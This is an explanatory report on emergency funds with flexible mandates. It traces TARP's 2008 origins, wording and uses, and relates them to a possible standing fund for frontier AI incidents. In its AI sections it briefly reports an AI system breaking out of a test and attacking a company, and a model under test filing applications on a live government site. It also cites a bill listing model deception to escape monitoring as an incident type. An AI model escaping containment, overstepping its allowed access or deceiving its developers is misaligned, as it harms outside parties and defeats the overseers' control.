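# Emergency funds with flexible mandates: the Troubled Asset Relief Program and a standing fund for AI incidents

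## What a pre-authorised emergency fund is, and why AI incidents raise the question

A pre-authorised emergency fund is public money that a legislature approves before an emergency, so that officials can begin paying without waiting for a vote. But legislators then have to state what the money is for before anyone knows quite what will go wrong. If they state it loosely, officials may spend the money on something the legislators never had in mind.

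This happened in the United States in 2008. On 3 October Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which gave the Treasury up to $700 billion, after a debate that was mostly about buying bad mortgage assets from banks. On 14 October the Treasury announced that it would buy shares in the banks instead. Officials who ran the programme have argued ever since that the switch saved it. If they are right, Congress got a good result from a fund whose main use it had not debated, which complicates the design of future funds.

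The next emergency fund might be for artificial intelligence. In 2026, legislators in more than one country began to ask what a government should be able to do when a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) causes serious harm or is about to. So far they have talked mainly about powers to switch models off, and much less about money.

### From a vote to a payment

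Public money in the United States normally passes through four steps. The first is authorisation, in which Congress passes a law that creates a programme and sets its purpose. The second is appropriation, in which Congress permits an agency to draw a stated sum from the Treasury. The Constitution forbids any withdrawal without this permission. The third is obligation, in which the agency legally commits itself to pay by signing a contract or awarding a grant. The last is payment, which can come years later.

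TARP's accounts show the gap between the last two steps. By August 2014 the Treasury had obligated $38.45 billion to help for homeowners but had paid out only $13.06 billion of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's status report, *Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP)*. Across the whole programme, it had obligated $456.56 billion and paid out $424.78 billion. When a government is said to have "committed" money to an emergency, the word could refer to any of the four steps, so it helps to check which one is meant.

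Authorisation and appropriation are the slow steps, by design. Different committees handle them, both chambers must agree on one text, and the president must sign it. Regular appropriations also follow a yearly calendar, so an emergency that falls outside it needs a special bill. In 2008, with markets close to panic, Congress dealt with both steps in a single law, the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act (EESA). This was extremely fast for Congress, but it still took 14 days from the Treasury's proposal to the president's signature, including one defeat in the House.

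A pre-authorised fund saves this time because the legislature has already taken the first two steps. People often confuse two other properties of emergency funds, being standing and having a flexible mandate. A standing fund continues to exist between emergencies. A fund has a flexible mandate if its legal purpose is broad enough for officials to choose or change the remedy without a new law. For example, a fund that may only repay the depositors of failed banks can exist for decades but has no flexibility.

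TARP was nearly the opposite, with a very wide mandate that Congress approved only once the crisis was under way. Its authority to make new purchases ended after two years. TARP was therefore not strictly pre-authorised, although some uses of the money came after the approval, such as the Treasury's support for General Motors and Chrysler. It provides direct evidence about flexible mandates but only indirect evidence about standing funds, so assessing those requires other cases.

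### A bank in four lines

Why should it matter whether a government buys a bank's assets or its shares? The answer needs a little accounting. Take an imaginary bank, in billions of dollars:

| Line | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash | 5 |
| Loans and securities | 95 |
| Deposits and other borrowing | 92 |
| Capital | 8 |

The first two lines are what the bank owns, 100 in all, and the third is what it owes. Capital is the difference, which belongs to the shareholders. Because it is a difference and not a separate reserve of cash, every dollar lost on the loans reduces it by a dollar. If this bank's loans and securities lose 10 in value, the bank owns 90, owes 92 and is insolvent.

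A bank can also be illiquid. Suppose its loans are sound, but depositors and lenders ask for 10 back this week and it has only 5 in cash. The bank is worth more than it owes but cannot pay. *The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act and Recent Financial Turmoil* (Webel and Murphy, 2009), written for Congress three months after the act, distinguishes illiquidity from too little capital and gives different remedies for each. The classical remedy for illiquidity is for a central bank to lend freely at a high interest rate. Too little capital is harder to fix, and in earlier crises governments either put capital into weak firms or closed them.

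In practice, a shortage of cash can push a bank towards insolvency. To raise the missing 5, the imaginary bank must sell securities quickly. If frightened buyers pay only half of book value, it must sell securities recorded at 10 to raise 5, and its capital falls from 8 to 3. In September 2008 outsiders could not tell which banks were insolvent and which were only short of cash, because nobody was sure who held the bad mortgage securities or what they would sell for. Lenders therefore had reason to avoid sound and unsound banks alike.

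A government can add capital to a bank directly by buying new shares, which is called a capital injection. If it buys shares worth 10 in the imaginary bank, cash rises by 10 and so does capital, because the bank doesn't have to repay the money on a fixed date. The Treasury chose preferred shares, which pay a set dividend before ordinary shareholders receive anything. They usually carry no vote, so the state can own a large stake without running the bank. The Treasury also took warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed now. A warrant is worth little if the bank stays weak but much more if it recovers, so taxpayers share in any recovery their money brings about.

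All such rescues raise the problem of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. Lenders who expect a rescue have little reason to ask what a bank does with their money, so the bank can borrow cheaply and gamble. The classical remedy includes a high interest rate partly to discourage this. A standing fund makes the problem worse in one respect, since everyone can read its terms beforehand. But the problem remains without a fund if everyone expects the government to pay anyway.

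The same worry has reached AI policy. In September 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that the companies, not the government, must answer for the harm. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility." A later secretary might not be able to hold to that position during a disaster.

### TARP in one paragraph

Under EESA the Treasury could buy or insure up to $700 billion of "troubled assets", a term that Congress defined broadly. The Treasury's first large scheme, the Capital Purchase Program, paid about $205 billion for preferred shares in banks. Other schemes supported the insurer AIG, car makers, consumer and small-business lending, and homeowners at risk of losing their homes. The Treasury eventually helped to buy some mortgage securities, but that scheme paid out only $18.6 billion. In 2010 Congress cut the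 ceiling to $475 billion, stopped the Treasury from reusing repaid money, and barred new schemes. The authority to make new purchases ended on 3 October that year, though payments under existing contracts continued.

### What counts as an AI incident

An emergency fund needs a definition of the event it covers, but the best-known definitions of an AI incident were written for another purpose. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) was written for the OECD to support a common reporting system. It counts as an incident any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. This includes copyright infringement during training. Such a broad definition suits a register, where extra entries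 do little harm, but it is too broad for deciding when to open an emergency fund.

Their narrower category, the serious AI incident, requires a death, serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of infrastructure, or something of similar weight. This is closer to what a fund needs, but it covers only harm that has already happened. Perset and Aranda call an event that could plausibly lead to harm a hazard, and they count near misses as hazards too. An emergency fund has to cover some hazards, because money for containment does most good before the damage is complete. For a fund's purposes, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes serious harm or is about to.

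"About to" is the weak point of this definition, since someone has to judge whether it applies. American legislators have run into the same problem. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident": theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), loss of control of a model, a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, and actual harm from a catastrophic risk. Only the last requires anyone to have suffered harm. The bill sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

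Two events explain much of the sudden interest. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models after a report that researchers had bypassed one model's safeguards. In July, an OpenAI system broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Days later, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

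Chinese planners had already listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases in the national emergency plan of February 2025, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

### Whether any country has such a fund

English-language searches on 6 December 2026 found no country that had enacted a fund dedicated to frontier AI incidents. The results were mostly American and British, so the searches may have missed a fund elsewhere.

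Other evidence from the United States is consistent with this finding. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, showed only one enacted federal AI law as of 3 August: the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent. Obernolte's bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. Its only charge on developers that resembles a contribution is a fee to cover the cost of keeping a register of them. The bill would not pay to repair a hospital's computers or compensate anyone. A second group of House members plans a SAFE AI Act with "targeted emergency authority" to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

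The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of any power to halt a model's deployment and inadequate means of redress for people harmed by AI. Britain also appears to have no money set aside for AI incidents.

Some proposals resemble an incident fund but differ in purpose or funding. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to tax AI companies to build a sovereign wealth fund, a state investment fund that would pay dividends to the public and support housing (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). Another bill would tax AI tokens, the small units of text that models process, to pay for jobs in building and care work if automation causes mass unemployment (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Both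 address slow economic change rather than incidents. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) comes closer, proposing an insurer that the frontier companies would own jointly, with their own money at stake and peer review of incidents. The insurer's money would be private rather than approved by a legislature.

### Speed, legitimacy and oversight

Comparing TARP with other funds, including an AI incident fund that does not exist yet, requires tests that an outsider could apply from the public record. Three tests are enough, but doing well on one tends to make it harder to do well on the others.

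Speed is the time from alarm to first useful payment. The alarm is the moment when a responsible person tells the authorities that something is wrong, which may be long after the event. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts how an Anthropic model under test filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website between May and August. The company disclosed this in October, so a fund's managers could not have responded in June. Obernolte's bill would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they have good reason to believe one has occurred. The interval ends only when money is paid. The Treasury announced its plan to buy bank shares 25 days after its TARP proposal of 19 September, but no bank had yet received any money under the programme. A credible promise may do some good by itself in a bank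 panic, but it is better to record that effect separately than to count the promise as a payment.

Legitimacy is whether the legislators who voted for the money and the people who pay for it accept how it is used. A payment can be legal and still seem like a trick to both groups. Evidence of legitimacy includes later votes to restrict the fund, opinion polls, and later statements by legislators who voted for the fund. This evidence can be ambiguous. For example, in January 2009 the House passed a bill with stricter conditions for TARP's recipients, and a member could have supported it out of anger at the switch to bank shares or just because they wanted the new policy to be better run.

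Oversight means that someone independent of the spending agency can see the spending and correct it in time. A fund can give an overseer the power to see spending without the power to correct it. Under EESA, for example, before buying anything other than mortgage assets, the Treasury secretary had to determine that the purchase was necessary for financial stability and notify Congress of that determination, but Webel and Murphy note that he did not need its approval.

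## How the Treasury got $700 billion in two weeks in 2008

Congress passed EESA two weeks after the Treasury asked for it, but Treasury officials had written down the main options in the spring. They did not take the options to Congress then because they were sure Congress would say no.

### The "break the glass" memo

In mid-March 2008 the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed, and the Federal Reserve (the Fed, the US central bank) financed its sale to J. P. Morgan. Treasury officials decided to prepare for something worse. Phillip Swagel, the assistant secretary for economic policy, and his colleague Neel Kashkari wrote a memo on what the government could do if banks across the system ran short of capital. Officials called it the "break the glass" plan, after the pane over a fire alarm. Swagel (2009), in *The Financial Crisis*, recalls more than a dozen drafts, which he and Kashkari discussed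 with the Fed through March and April. Kashkari later described the result as ten pages with "No details, just concepts" (quoted in McCormick 2023, *Break the Glass*).

Swagel and Kashkari saw four options for the government. It could buy the bad mortgage assets from the banks, insure the assets while the banks kept them, buy shares in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages into government-guaranteed loans. Refinancing was meant to help more homeowners keep paying. If they did, the securities built on their mortgages would recover, and so would the banks that held them.

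The Treasury had in mind a fund of $500 billion, based on outside estimates that American financial institutions would lose about $250 billion on mortgage securities. The fund was twice as large as the estimated losses, presumably because a dollar spent on assets adds much less than a dollar of capital. If a bank sells a loan for exactly its book value, it swaps one asset for another and its capital doesn't change. Swagel expected some of the money to go into bank shares and the banks to raise more capital privately, and he thought the combination would roughly cover the losses.

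Every option needed a new law. In April the economy was still growing, and tax rebates from a stimulus law passed in February were only starting to reach households, so legislators had no visible emergency to respond to. Swagel calls it "unimaginable" that Congress would have given a Treasury secretary such a fund then, and "doubly unimaginable" that it could have done so without the Treasury using the fund at once. He doesn't explain why, but lenders who saw Congress set aside $500 billion for the banks would probably have concluded that the Treasury expected banks to fail. They would have pulled their money out, and the Treasury would have had to spend the fund.

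His colleagues also feared that if they asked for emergency powers and Congress refused, the refusal might itself set off the collapse, so they waited (Jester, Nason and Norton, 2018, *Bank Capital, Phase 1*). Congress would act only when Treasury secretary Henry Paulson and Fed chairman Ben Bernanke could truthfully say that disaster was close, and Swagel adds that by then "it could well be too late".

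Nobody tested this prediction, and it came from the people who would have had to make the request. Swagel concedes that readers will find his account defensive. Congress also gave the Treasury an even more open-ended power that same summer, which is awkward for his argument.

### The power over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were companies with private shareholders and a charter from Congress. They bought mortgages from lenders, bundled them into securities and guaranteed that investors would be paid. In 2006 they owned or guaranteed more than $5 trillion of mortgages and mortgage securities, or almost half the country's home loans, according to *Rescuing the Mortgage Giants* (Jester, Kabaker and colleagues, 2018). No law obliged the US government to honour the companies' debts, but investors, including foreign governments, assumed that it would and lent to them at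 low interest rates.

By the end of June 2008, the two companies' shares had lost more than 70 percent of their value in a year. They lost half of what was left in the first two weeks of July. Paulson wanted new powers, but he saw a "catch-22" in asking for them. Asking could confirm to investors how fragile the companies were, and if Congress then failed to act, markets might implode.

On Sunday 13 July, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked for authority to lend to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and to buy their shares until the end of 2009, with no limit on the amount except the legal ceiling on the federal debt. The Treasury could already lend each company up to $2.25 billion, a sum that dated from the early 1970s.

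Two days later he defended this at a Senate Banking Committee hearing, published as *Recent Developments in U.S. Financial Markets and Regulatory Responses to Them* (2010). He told senators that if you have a squirt gun in your pocket, you may have to take it out, but if you have a bazooka and people know about it, "you may not have to take it out."

Government backing can stop a run on a sound company without any money being spent. Suppose the company has to renew its short-term loans every few weeks. A lender may refuse to renew only because she fears that the other lenders will refuse. If they all know that the government will supply whatever is missing, none of them has that reason to refuse, and the government never has to pay. A small fund can instead start a run, since lenders can work out when it will be empty and race to get out before then. Paulson told the senators that a limit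 set too low would be "a self-fulfilling prophecy". For the same reason, he would not name a trigger for government support. When Senator Richard Shelby suggested some, such as a share price below a dollar or a failure to sell debt, Paulson answered that such limits would be self-defeating.

The Congressional Budget Office (2008), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, thought Paulson might be right. On 22 July it put the chance that the power would expire unused at "probably better than 50 percent". It still expected an average cost of $25 billion because the possible losses were so large. It saw an almost 5 percent chance that the companies would lose more than $100 billion beyond the losses they had already recognised. The office also warned that, nine days after Paulson's request, investors already seemed to be counting on the new power, so refusing it could trigger turmoil.

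Congress passed the law on 30 July. On 7 September, 39 days later, the companies' regulator took control of both, and the Treasury promised to put up to $100 billion into each. Retail Banker International reported that their shares fell 89 and 83 percent the next day.

The Treasury had to use its authority to fund Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac mostly because the companies were not sound. A promise of unlimited support can stop a run on a healthy company, but an insolvent one needs actual money even if its lenders are calm. Paulson had ordered a review of the companies' finances at the end of July, and in August his advisers at Morgan Stanley reported that both looked deeply insolvent. Fed examiners estimated combined losses of $60 to $70 billion.

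Swagel infers from the prices that summer that investors mostly believed the government would back the companies' debt, but already doubted that the companies were solvent. The companies could still borrow, but their shares kept falling, and the gap between the interest rates on Fannie Mae's five-year debt and the Treasury's rose from about 0.65 percentage points in early June to 0.94 on 5 September.

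The shareholders were behaving sensibly. Paulson's promise protected Fannie Mae's lenders but did not settle what he would demand in return for new capital. If the terms were harsh, existing shares would be worth almost nothing, and his greater power increased that risk. As the share price sank, private investors became less likely to supply the capital that the Congressional Budget Office's more optimistic scenario depended on. Investors could undermine the promise just by waiting to see the terms, even if no speculator set out to attack it.

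Doubts about the government's support for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac continued after it took them over. Officials had wanted to leave the amount of support open, but government lawyers advised them to name a figure, so the Treasury pledged up to $100 billion for each company. Observers soon asked whether that was enough. The Obama administration doubled the limit in May 2009, and that December it replaced the fixed limit with a formula that rose with the companies' losses until the end of 2012. The Treasury eventually put in $191 billion, and by 2018 it had received more than $285 billion in dividends.

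The July law therefore failed as a deterrent, but it did make money available in advance. Without it, Paulson could not have announced the takeover and its financing together on a Sunday. The episode also suggests that Swagel was right that a large rescue fund created in the spring would not have stayed unspent for long. His claim about Congress needs narrowing, because legislators did grant an enormous power before a failure, and in only 17 days. But they granted it for two companies whose share prices made their troubles obvious, which is quite different from voting $500 billion for the whole banking system in April, when markets were calm.

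### Three pages and two votes

On 15 September the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. The next day the Fed rescued the insurer AIG, and a large money market fund announced that its shares were worth less than a dollar. Such funds lend out savers' cash for short periods, and savers had considered them as safe as bank accounts. Investors withdrew about $200 billion from money market funds between 5 and 19 September. To conserve cash, the funds bought less commercial paper, the short-term debt that large companies sell to cover wages and other bills. Companies began calling the Treasury to say they might not make payroll.

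On Wednesday 17 September Paulson gave his staff three principles. Their plan should be simple enough for investors to understand, and it should be decisive and overwhelming, a lesson he took from the unsettled summer of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. And Congress had to endorse it explicitly. This last principle ruled out using the $300 billion that the July housing law had also authorised for a mortgage programme that had not yet started, though a creative lawyer might have found a way to do so. Paulson gave up some speed for legitimacy by refusing, as Swagel recalls, to look for such loopholes.

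But he did not make every measure wait for Congress. On Friday 19 September the Treasury announced a guarantee for money market funds, backed by its main existing source of emergency money, and the Fed offered loans to banks that would buy commercial paper from the funds. These steps slowed the run immediately, according to *Crisis and Panic*, a chapter from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report. No further fund failed under the guarantee, and Swagel expected taxpayers to profit from its fees. Paulson's bazooka argument did hold in September for funds whose assets were mostly sound.

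On the evening of 18 September, Paulson and Bernanke told congressional leaders that the financial system was in danger and asked for $700 billion. A three-page draft law followed on Saturday the 20th. It would have let the Treasury secretary buy "mortgage-related assets" from any financial institution with headquarters in the United States, on whatever terms he chose, for two years. The $700 billion limit applied to what the Treasury held at any one time, so it could sell assets and use the money again. The draft also required him to consider financial stability and the protection of taxpayers (section 3) and to report to Congress (section 4).

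Section 8 of the draft from the U.S. Treasury (2008), which drew most of the objections, stated that the secretary's decisions "may not be reviewed by any court of law or any administrative agency." The draft also included an increase in the federal debt limit to $11.315 trillion.

Swagel says that the Treasury meant the draft as a starting point, not a demand, and that its brevity was a communication mistake. Kashkari told the inquiry that officials knew they would get "one shot at this authority" and deliberately wrote the draft so that they could do whatever they needed to do. The two accounts are compatible, since negotiators can ask for more than they expect to get, but Kashkari's account makes it unlikely that the draft was broad because it was written in haste.

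Congress spent the next week adding to the three-page draft. Democrats wanted to limit executives' pay and let bankruptcy courts change the terms of mortgages, according to Willkie (2008), a law firm that followed the talks. Christopher Dodd, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, also proposed that a fifth of any profits go to affordable housing. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *An Initial Review of the Bailout Agreement* objected that the text still gave the secretary so much discretion that courts might strike it down. Congress eventually accepted fairly modest limits on pay, required banks to give the government warrants, added several watchdogs and released the money in instalments. The secretary's authority to buy remained broad, and the final definition of a troubled asset was wider than the draft's.

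Negotiators reached a deal with the leaders of both parties late on Saturday 27 September. On Monday the 29th the House of Representatives voted it down, 228 to 205. Share prices had their worst day since the crash of October 1987, and investors lost more than $1 trillion.

The Senate then passed a second version on 1 October, by 74 to 25. This version also raised the limit on insured bank deposits and extended some expiring tax breaks. The House passed it on 3 October, by 263 to 171, and President George W. Bush signed it the same day. Support in the House had grown by 58 votes in four days. Share prices had fallen and the bill had been expanded between the two House votes, so we can't tell from the vote counts alone which of these changed members' minds.

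The table shows each step alongside what markets were doing. The VIX index, calculated from option prices, measures how sharply traders expect American share prices to swing. The 8.8 percent fall comes from Jester and colleagues' account of the bank rescue, and the rest comes from Swagel.

| Date in 2008 | Step | Markets |
|---|---|---|
| 17 September | Paulson sets out his three principles | Overnight rate on asset-backed commercial paper reaches 5.7%, up from 2.4% on 12 September |
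| 18 September | Paulson and Bernanke ask congressional leaders for the fund | Shares rally strongly before the meeting |
| 19 September | Treasury guarantees money market funds | VIX at about 30 |
| 20 September | Treasury sends Congress the three-page draft | Closed (Saturday) |
| 29 September | House rejects the bill | S&P 500 share index falls 8.8% |
| 3 October | House passes the second version and Bush signs it | VIX at 45 |
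| 10 October | One week after enactment | VIX at 70; Dow Jones share index down 18% in the week |

The last two rows are surprising because investors, who had reacted badly when the House refused the money, did not calm down when it agreed. After the law passed, the rates at which banks lent to one another for one and three months rose by another percentage point, and the amount of commercial paper outstanding shrank by a further $160 billion, or nearly a tenth. Several European governments were taking over failing banks in the same days. The Treasury had the authority to buy assets but had not yet bought any, and few people outside the Treasury knew what it would buy first.

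### The price of asking in mid-crisis

Paulson and Bernanke had known for months that they could get a rescue fund only by declaring that the financial system was close to collapse. They did so privately to congressional leaders on September 18 and in public testimony on September 23 and 24. Swagel thinks these statements "must have contributed to the lockup in spending" that followed.

He has two effects in mind, alarm and a loss of faith in the government. As late as the end of September, officials struggled to persuade people that trouble in credit markets would affect anyone outside Wall Street. By mid-October everyone believed it, and families stopped spending and firms stopped hiring at about the same time. Americans who had just heard that the economy was in grave danger also watched Congress fail to pass the remedy. Whatever they thought of the remedy, they could see that the political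 system was struggling.

Officials rarely suggest that their own department's appeal for help made a recession worse, and Swagel gains nothing by doing so, which is a reason to take him seriously. But he does not estimate the size of the effect, and his evidence is mainly that spending collapsed soon after the testimony. Spending could also have fallen because households were losing wealth in their homes and shares, the job market had been weakening for months, and two of the country's largest banks, Washington Mutual and Wachovia, had collapsed. In February, Treasury economists had forecast that unemployment would reach 6.5 percent or more by the end of the year if financial markets did worse than expected, and it reached 7.2 percent in December. Swagel admits that the department's models could not capture a crisis of this kind, so the gap cannot be attributed to the testimony.

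The panic in the financial markets began before Paulson and Bernanke went to Congress, so the declaration did not start it. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission describes savers pulling out of money market funds from 15 September, including funds that held no Lehman debt, because they feared that others would run first. Hedge funds withdrew billions from Morgan Stanley in the same week. Share prices rose on the afternoon of the 18th, when a remark by Senator Charles Schumer about a "comprehensive solution" gave investors the first hint of a plan.

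Swagel considers what would have happened if the Treasury and the Fed had never asked for the $700 billion and had kept to narrower measures, such as guarantees for money market funds and support for commercial paper. Banks would have kept weakening as their mortgage assets lost value, and he thinks credit would probably have seized up anyway, "perhaps sooner than it did". Bernanke told the inquiry that all but one of the most important American financial institutions had been at risk of failing within a week or two. He was one of the two men who had raised the alarm, so he had an interest in showing that it was justified, but the withdrawals from the money market funds are evidence that doesn't depend on his testimony.

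The counterargument is therefore strong for banks and markets but weaker for households and ordinary firms. Most households and ordinary firms were not watching the commercial paper rate and may well have learned of the danger from the testimony. For them, the declaration probably brought some of the slump forward and may have deepened it, though nobody has a good way to estimate by how much.

The harm from the House's refusal is easier to see. The stock market's drop on 29 September came within hours of a vote that could have gone either way, as Treasury officials had feared in the spring. Frightened depositors and other bad news no doubt contributed. Still, a fund already in law, though it would not have repaired the mortgages, would have spared investors the shock of the vote and the two weeks of waiting.

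## The wording that let the money be used for something else

In 2008, the Treasury bought shares in banks and lent money to General Motors without a new law from Congress. Congress had already defined "troubled assets" in a way that covered the bank shares. Whether the Treasury needed a new law for the General Motors loan depends on what counts as a "financial institution", which no court ever settled.

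### What the secretary could buy, and from whom

Section 101 of the *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* (U.S. Congress, 2008) allowed the Treasury secretary to buy "troubled assets from any financial institution" on terms of his choosing. A purchase was therefore lawful only if the asset qualified as a troubled asset and the seller as a financial institution. Section 3(9) defines troubled assets in two clauses, which work quite differently.

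| | Mortgage clause, 3(9)(A) | Catch-all clause, 3(9)(B) |
|---|---|---|
| Assets covered | Home and commercial mortgages, and instruments based on or related to them | "any other financial instrument" |
| Latest date of issue | 14 March 2008 | None |
| What the secretary must determine | The purchase promotes financial market stability | The purchase is necessary to promote financial market stability |
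| Extra steps | None | Consult the Fed chairman; send the determination in writing to eight congressional committees |

The date in the mortgage clause falls on the weekend when Bear Stearns collapsed. Congress presumably chose it to stop lenders from making bad new mortgages and selling them to the government. The catch-all clause has no cutoff date, so the secretary could use it to buy something created after Congress voted.

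The extra steps were easy to meet. The secretary had to consult the Fed chairman but did not need his agreement. The committees could not veto a purchase, and he could buy before they responded. Congress also did not require him to explain his reasons. Still, a signed and dated letter gives later critics something definite to examine, which proved useful in the dispute over the carmakers.

Section 3(5) defines the seller as "any institution, including, but not limited to" banks, savings associations, credit unions, securities dealers and insurers. The institution must be subject to American law and have significant operations in the United States. Congress excluded foreign central banks and institutions owned by foreign governments, but it did not explain what an unlisted institution must have in common with a bank or an insurer to qualify.

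### How a bank share qualifies

A newly issued preferred share passes these tests as follows:

1. The seller is a bank, which Congress listed by name as a financial institution.
2. The share is not a mortgage, and a new one would miss the March cut-off anyway, so the mortgage clause is no help. But a share is a financial instrument in the ordinary sense, which brings it under the catch-all clause.
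3. The secretary consults the Fed chairman, determines that the purchase is necessary for market stability and writes to the committees.
4. He buys the share directly from the bank. Under section 113(d) he must also take warrants, unless his total purchases from that bank are small.

After these steps, the share is legally a troubled asset, even if nothing is wrong with the bank. The Treasury Department bought such shares through the Capital Purchase Program, which it described in a letter of 31 December 2008 as a way of providing capital to "healthy institutions".

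There are signs that some legislators expected capital injections. Section 103 listed nine things for the secretary to consider, including giving certain small banks enough help to become adequately capitalised again after the collapse of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac preferred shares. Buying these banks' loans at their current value would not restore the lost capital, so Congress probably had something closer to a share purchase in mind. On the day of the final vote, Barney Frank, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, put on record that Congress intended the Treasury to use "capital infusion and asset purchase approaches alone or in conjunction with each other". His statement appears in the *September Oversight Report* (2009) of the Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress created to review the programme. Frank had helped to negotiate the bill, though he could not speak for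 all 263 members who voted for it.

The rest of section 103 did little to narrow the secretary's choice. He had to consider taxpayers' returns, the national debt, jobs, families at risk of losing their homes, retirement savings, and the finances of cities and counties. These aims often conflict. For example, forgiving part of a mortgage may let a family keep its home but cost taxpayers money. Congress did not rank the aims, so a secretary could defend almost any purchase by citing one of them. The purposes in section 2 are just as broad. They include restoring "liquidity and stability to the financial system", protecting home values and college funds, and promoting economic growth.

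The Treasury's first draft barred courts from reviewing the secretary's decisions, but Congress restored review in section 119. A judge could set aside a decision that was arbitrary or contrary to law, but could not issue an injunction against a purchase except to remedy a breach of the Constitution. Even then, the injunction would not take effect for three days, or for longer if the secretary asked a higher court to suspend it. Someone who thought a purchase merely exceeded the act might win a ruling that it did, but probably only after the money had been spent.

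### Who added the catch-all clause?

Swagel argues that the Treasury could have bought bank shares even under its three-page draft, because the draft covered mortgage-related assets and he counts shares of companies that originate mortgages among those assets. Webel and Murphy describe the draft as limited to mortgage-related assets and the catch-all clause as a second definition that appeared in the act as passed.

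The text supports Webel and Murphy's reading. The Treasury Department's *Legislative Proposal for Treasury Authority to Purchase Mortgage-Related Assets* (2008) limits its definition of those assets to instruments issued on or before 17 September 2008. A capital injection normally requires new shares, because buying old ones from other investors gives the issuing bank no money. Swagel's reading would therefore have worked only for old shares that a bank still held itself, and only if a share in a mortgage lender counts as "related to" mortgages. But the draft also let the secretary define terms by regulation, without court review, so he might have been able to adopt Swagel's reading anyway.

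But the idea for the wider power appears to have come from the Treasury rather than Congress. On 20 September, the day the Treasury sent its draft, it also issued a fact sheet describing a discretion that the draft lacked. After consulting the Fed chairman, the secretary would be able "to purchase other assets, as deemed necessary to effectively stabilize financial markets", according to a Reuters report carried by Trend. *Proposal to Allow Treasury to Buy Mortgage-Related Assets to Address Financial Instability* (Murphy and Webel, 2008) recorded at the time that a revised draft with the catch-all clause was circulating by 21 September. It does not name the drafter, but the clause's match with the fact sheet points to the Treasury. Its summary of the revised draft does not mention a written determination, so Congress probably added that condition.

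Legislators had almost two weeks to notice that Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson could buy things other than mortgages, and the press had reported it, so they can't fairly complain that he hid the power. They have a better complaint about how he presented its likely use. Swagel insists that Paulson sincerely meant to buy mortgage assets and that there was no bait and switch. He also says that Paulson would have got "zero votes" from House Republicans for a plan to inject capital into banks. If both statements are true, the wide wording let House Republicans vote for a power they would have refused if Paulson had said he would use it to inject capital.

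### The loans to General Motors and Chrysler

Banks clearly qualified for TARP money because Congress had named them. In the autumn of 2008 General Motors (GM) and Chrysler were running out of credit, and the Bush administration at first denied that TARP could help them. On 7 November a White House spokesman told reporters that Congress had provided a separate Energy Department loan programme for carmakers, and that any further help was up to Congress. Paulson told the House Financial Services Committee on 18 November that he did not think TARP's purpose was to prevent a carmaker's failure.

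The Democratic leaders of both chambers disagreed. On 4 December they joined Frank and Dodd in writing to Bush to ask him to use some of the fund for carmakers. Six days later the House voted 237 to 170 to lend the two companies $14 billion from the Energy Department programme. A rescue bill failed in the Senate on 11 December because 52 members voted to take it up and 35 voted against, and supporters needed 60 votes to end debate.

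On 19 December, Bush announced that he would use TARP after all. GM would get loans of up to $13.4 billion and Chrysler $4 billion, together $3.4 billion more than the House had approved. The White House estimated that the companies' collapse would cost about 1.1 million jobs. The Obama administration later added much more, including money to keep both companies running through bankruptcy. By 2014 the programme for the car industry, which also covered the lender GMAC, had paid out $79.7 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service.

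The loans themselves raise little legal difficulty. When the Treasury lends to a company, it can be said to buy the company's obligation to repay, which is a financial instrument. Paulson sent the written determination on 23 December. In it he described the borrowers as "certain thrift and other holding companies" that made vehicles and provided credit for buying them. A thrift is a savings bank, so his phrase made the carmakers sound more like banks than they were.

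The difficulty is that the seller had to be a financial institution. The government offered two arguments that a carmaker is one. In GM's bankruptcy, the government's lawyers claimed that GM "plainly fits" the definition, because it is an institution under American law with significant operations in the country. When they quoted the definition, they replaced its list of banks and insurers with an ellipsis. On this reading, a steelworks or a chain of bakeries would also qualify. The Congressional Oversight Panel objected that courts usually assume legislators chose their words for a reason, and that this reading would make both the list and the word "financial" unnecessary.

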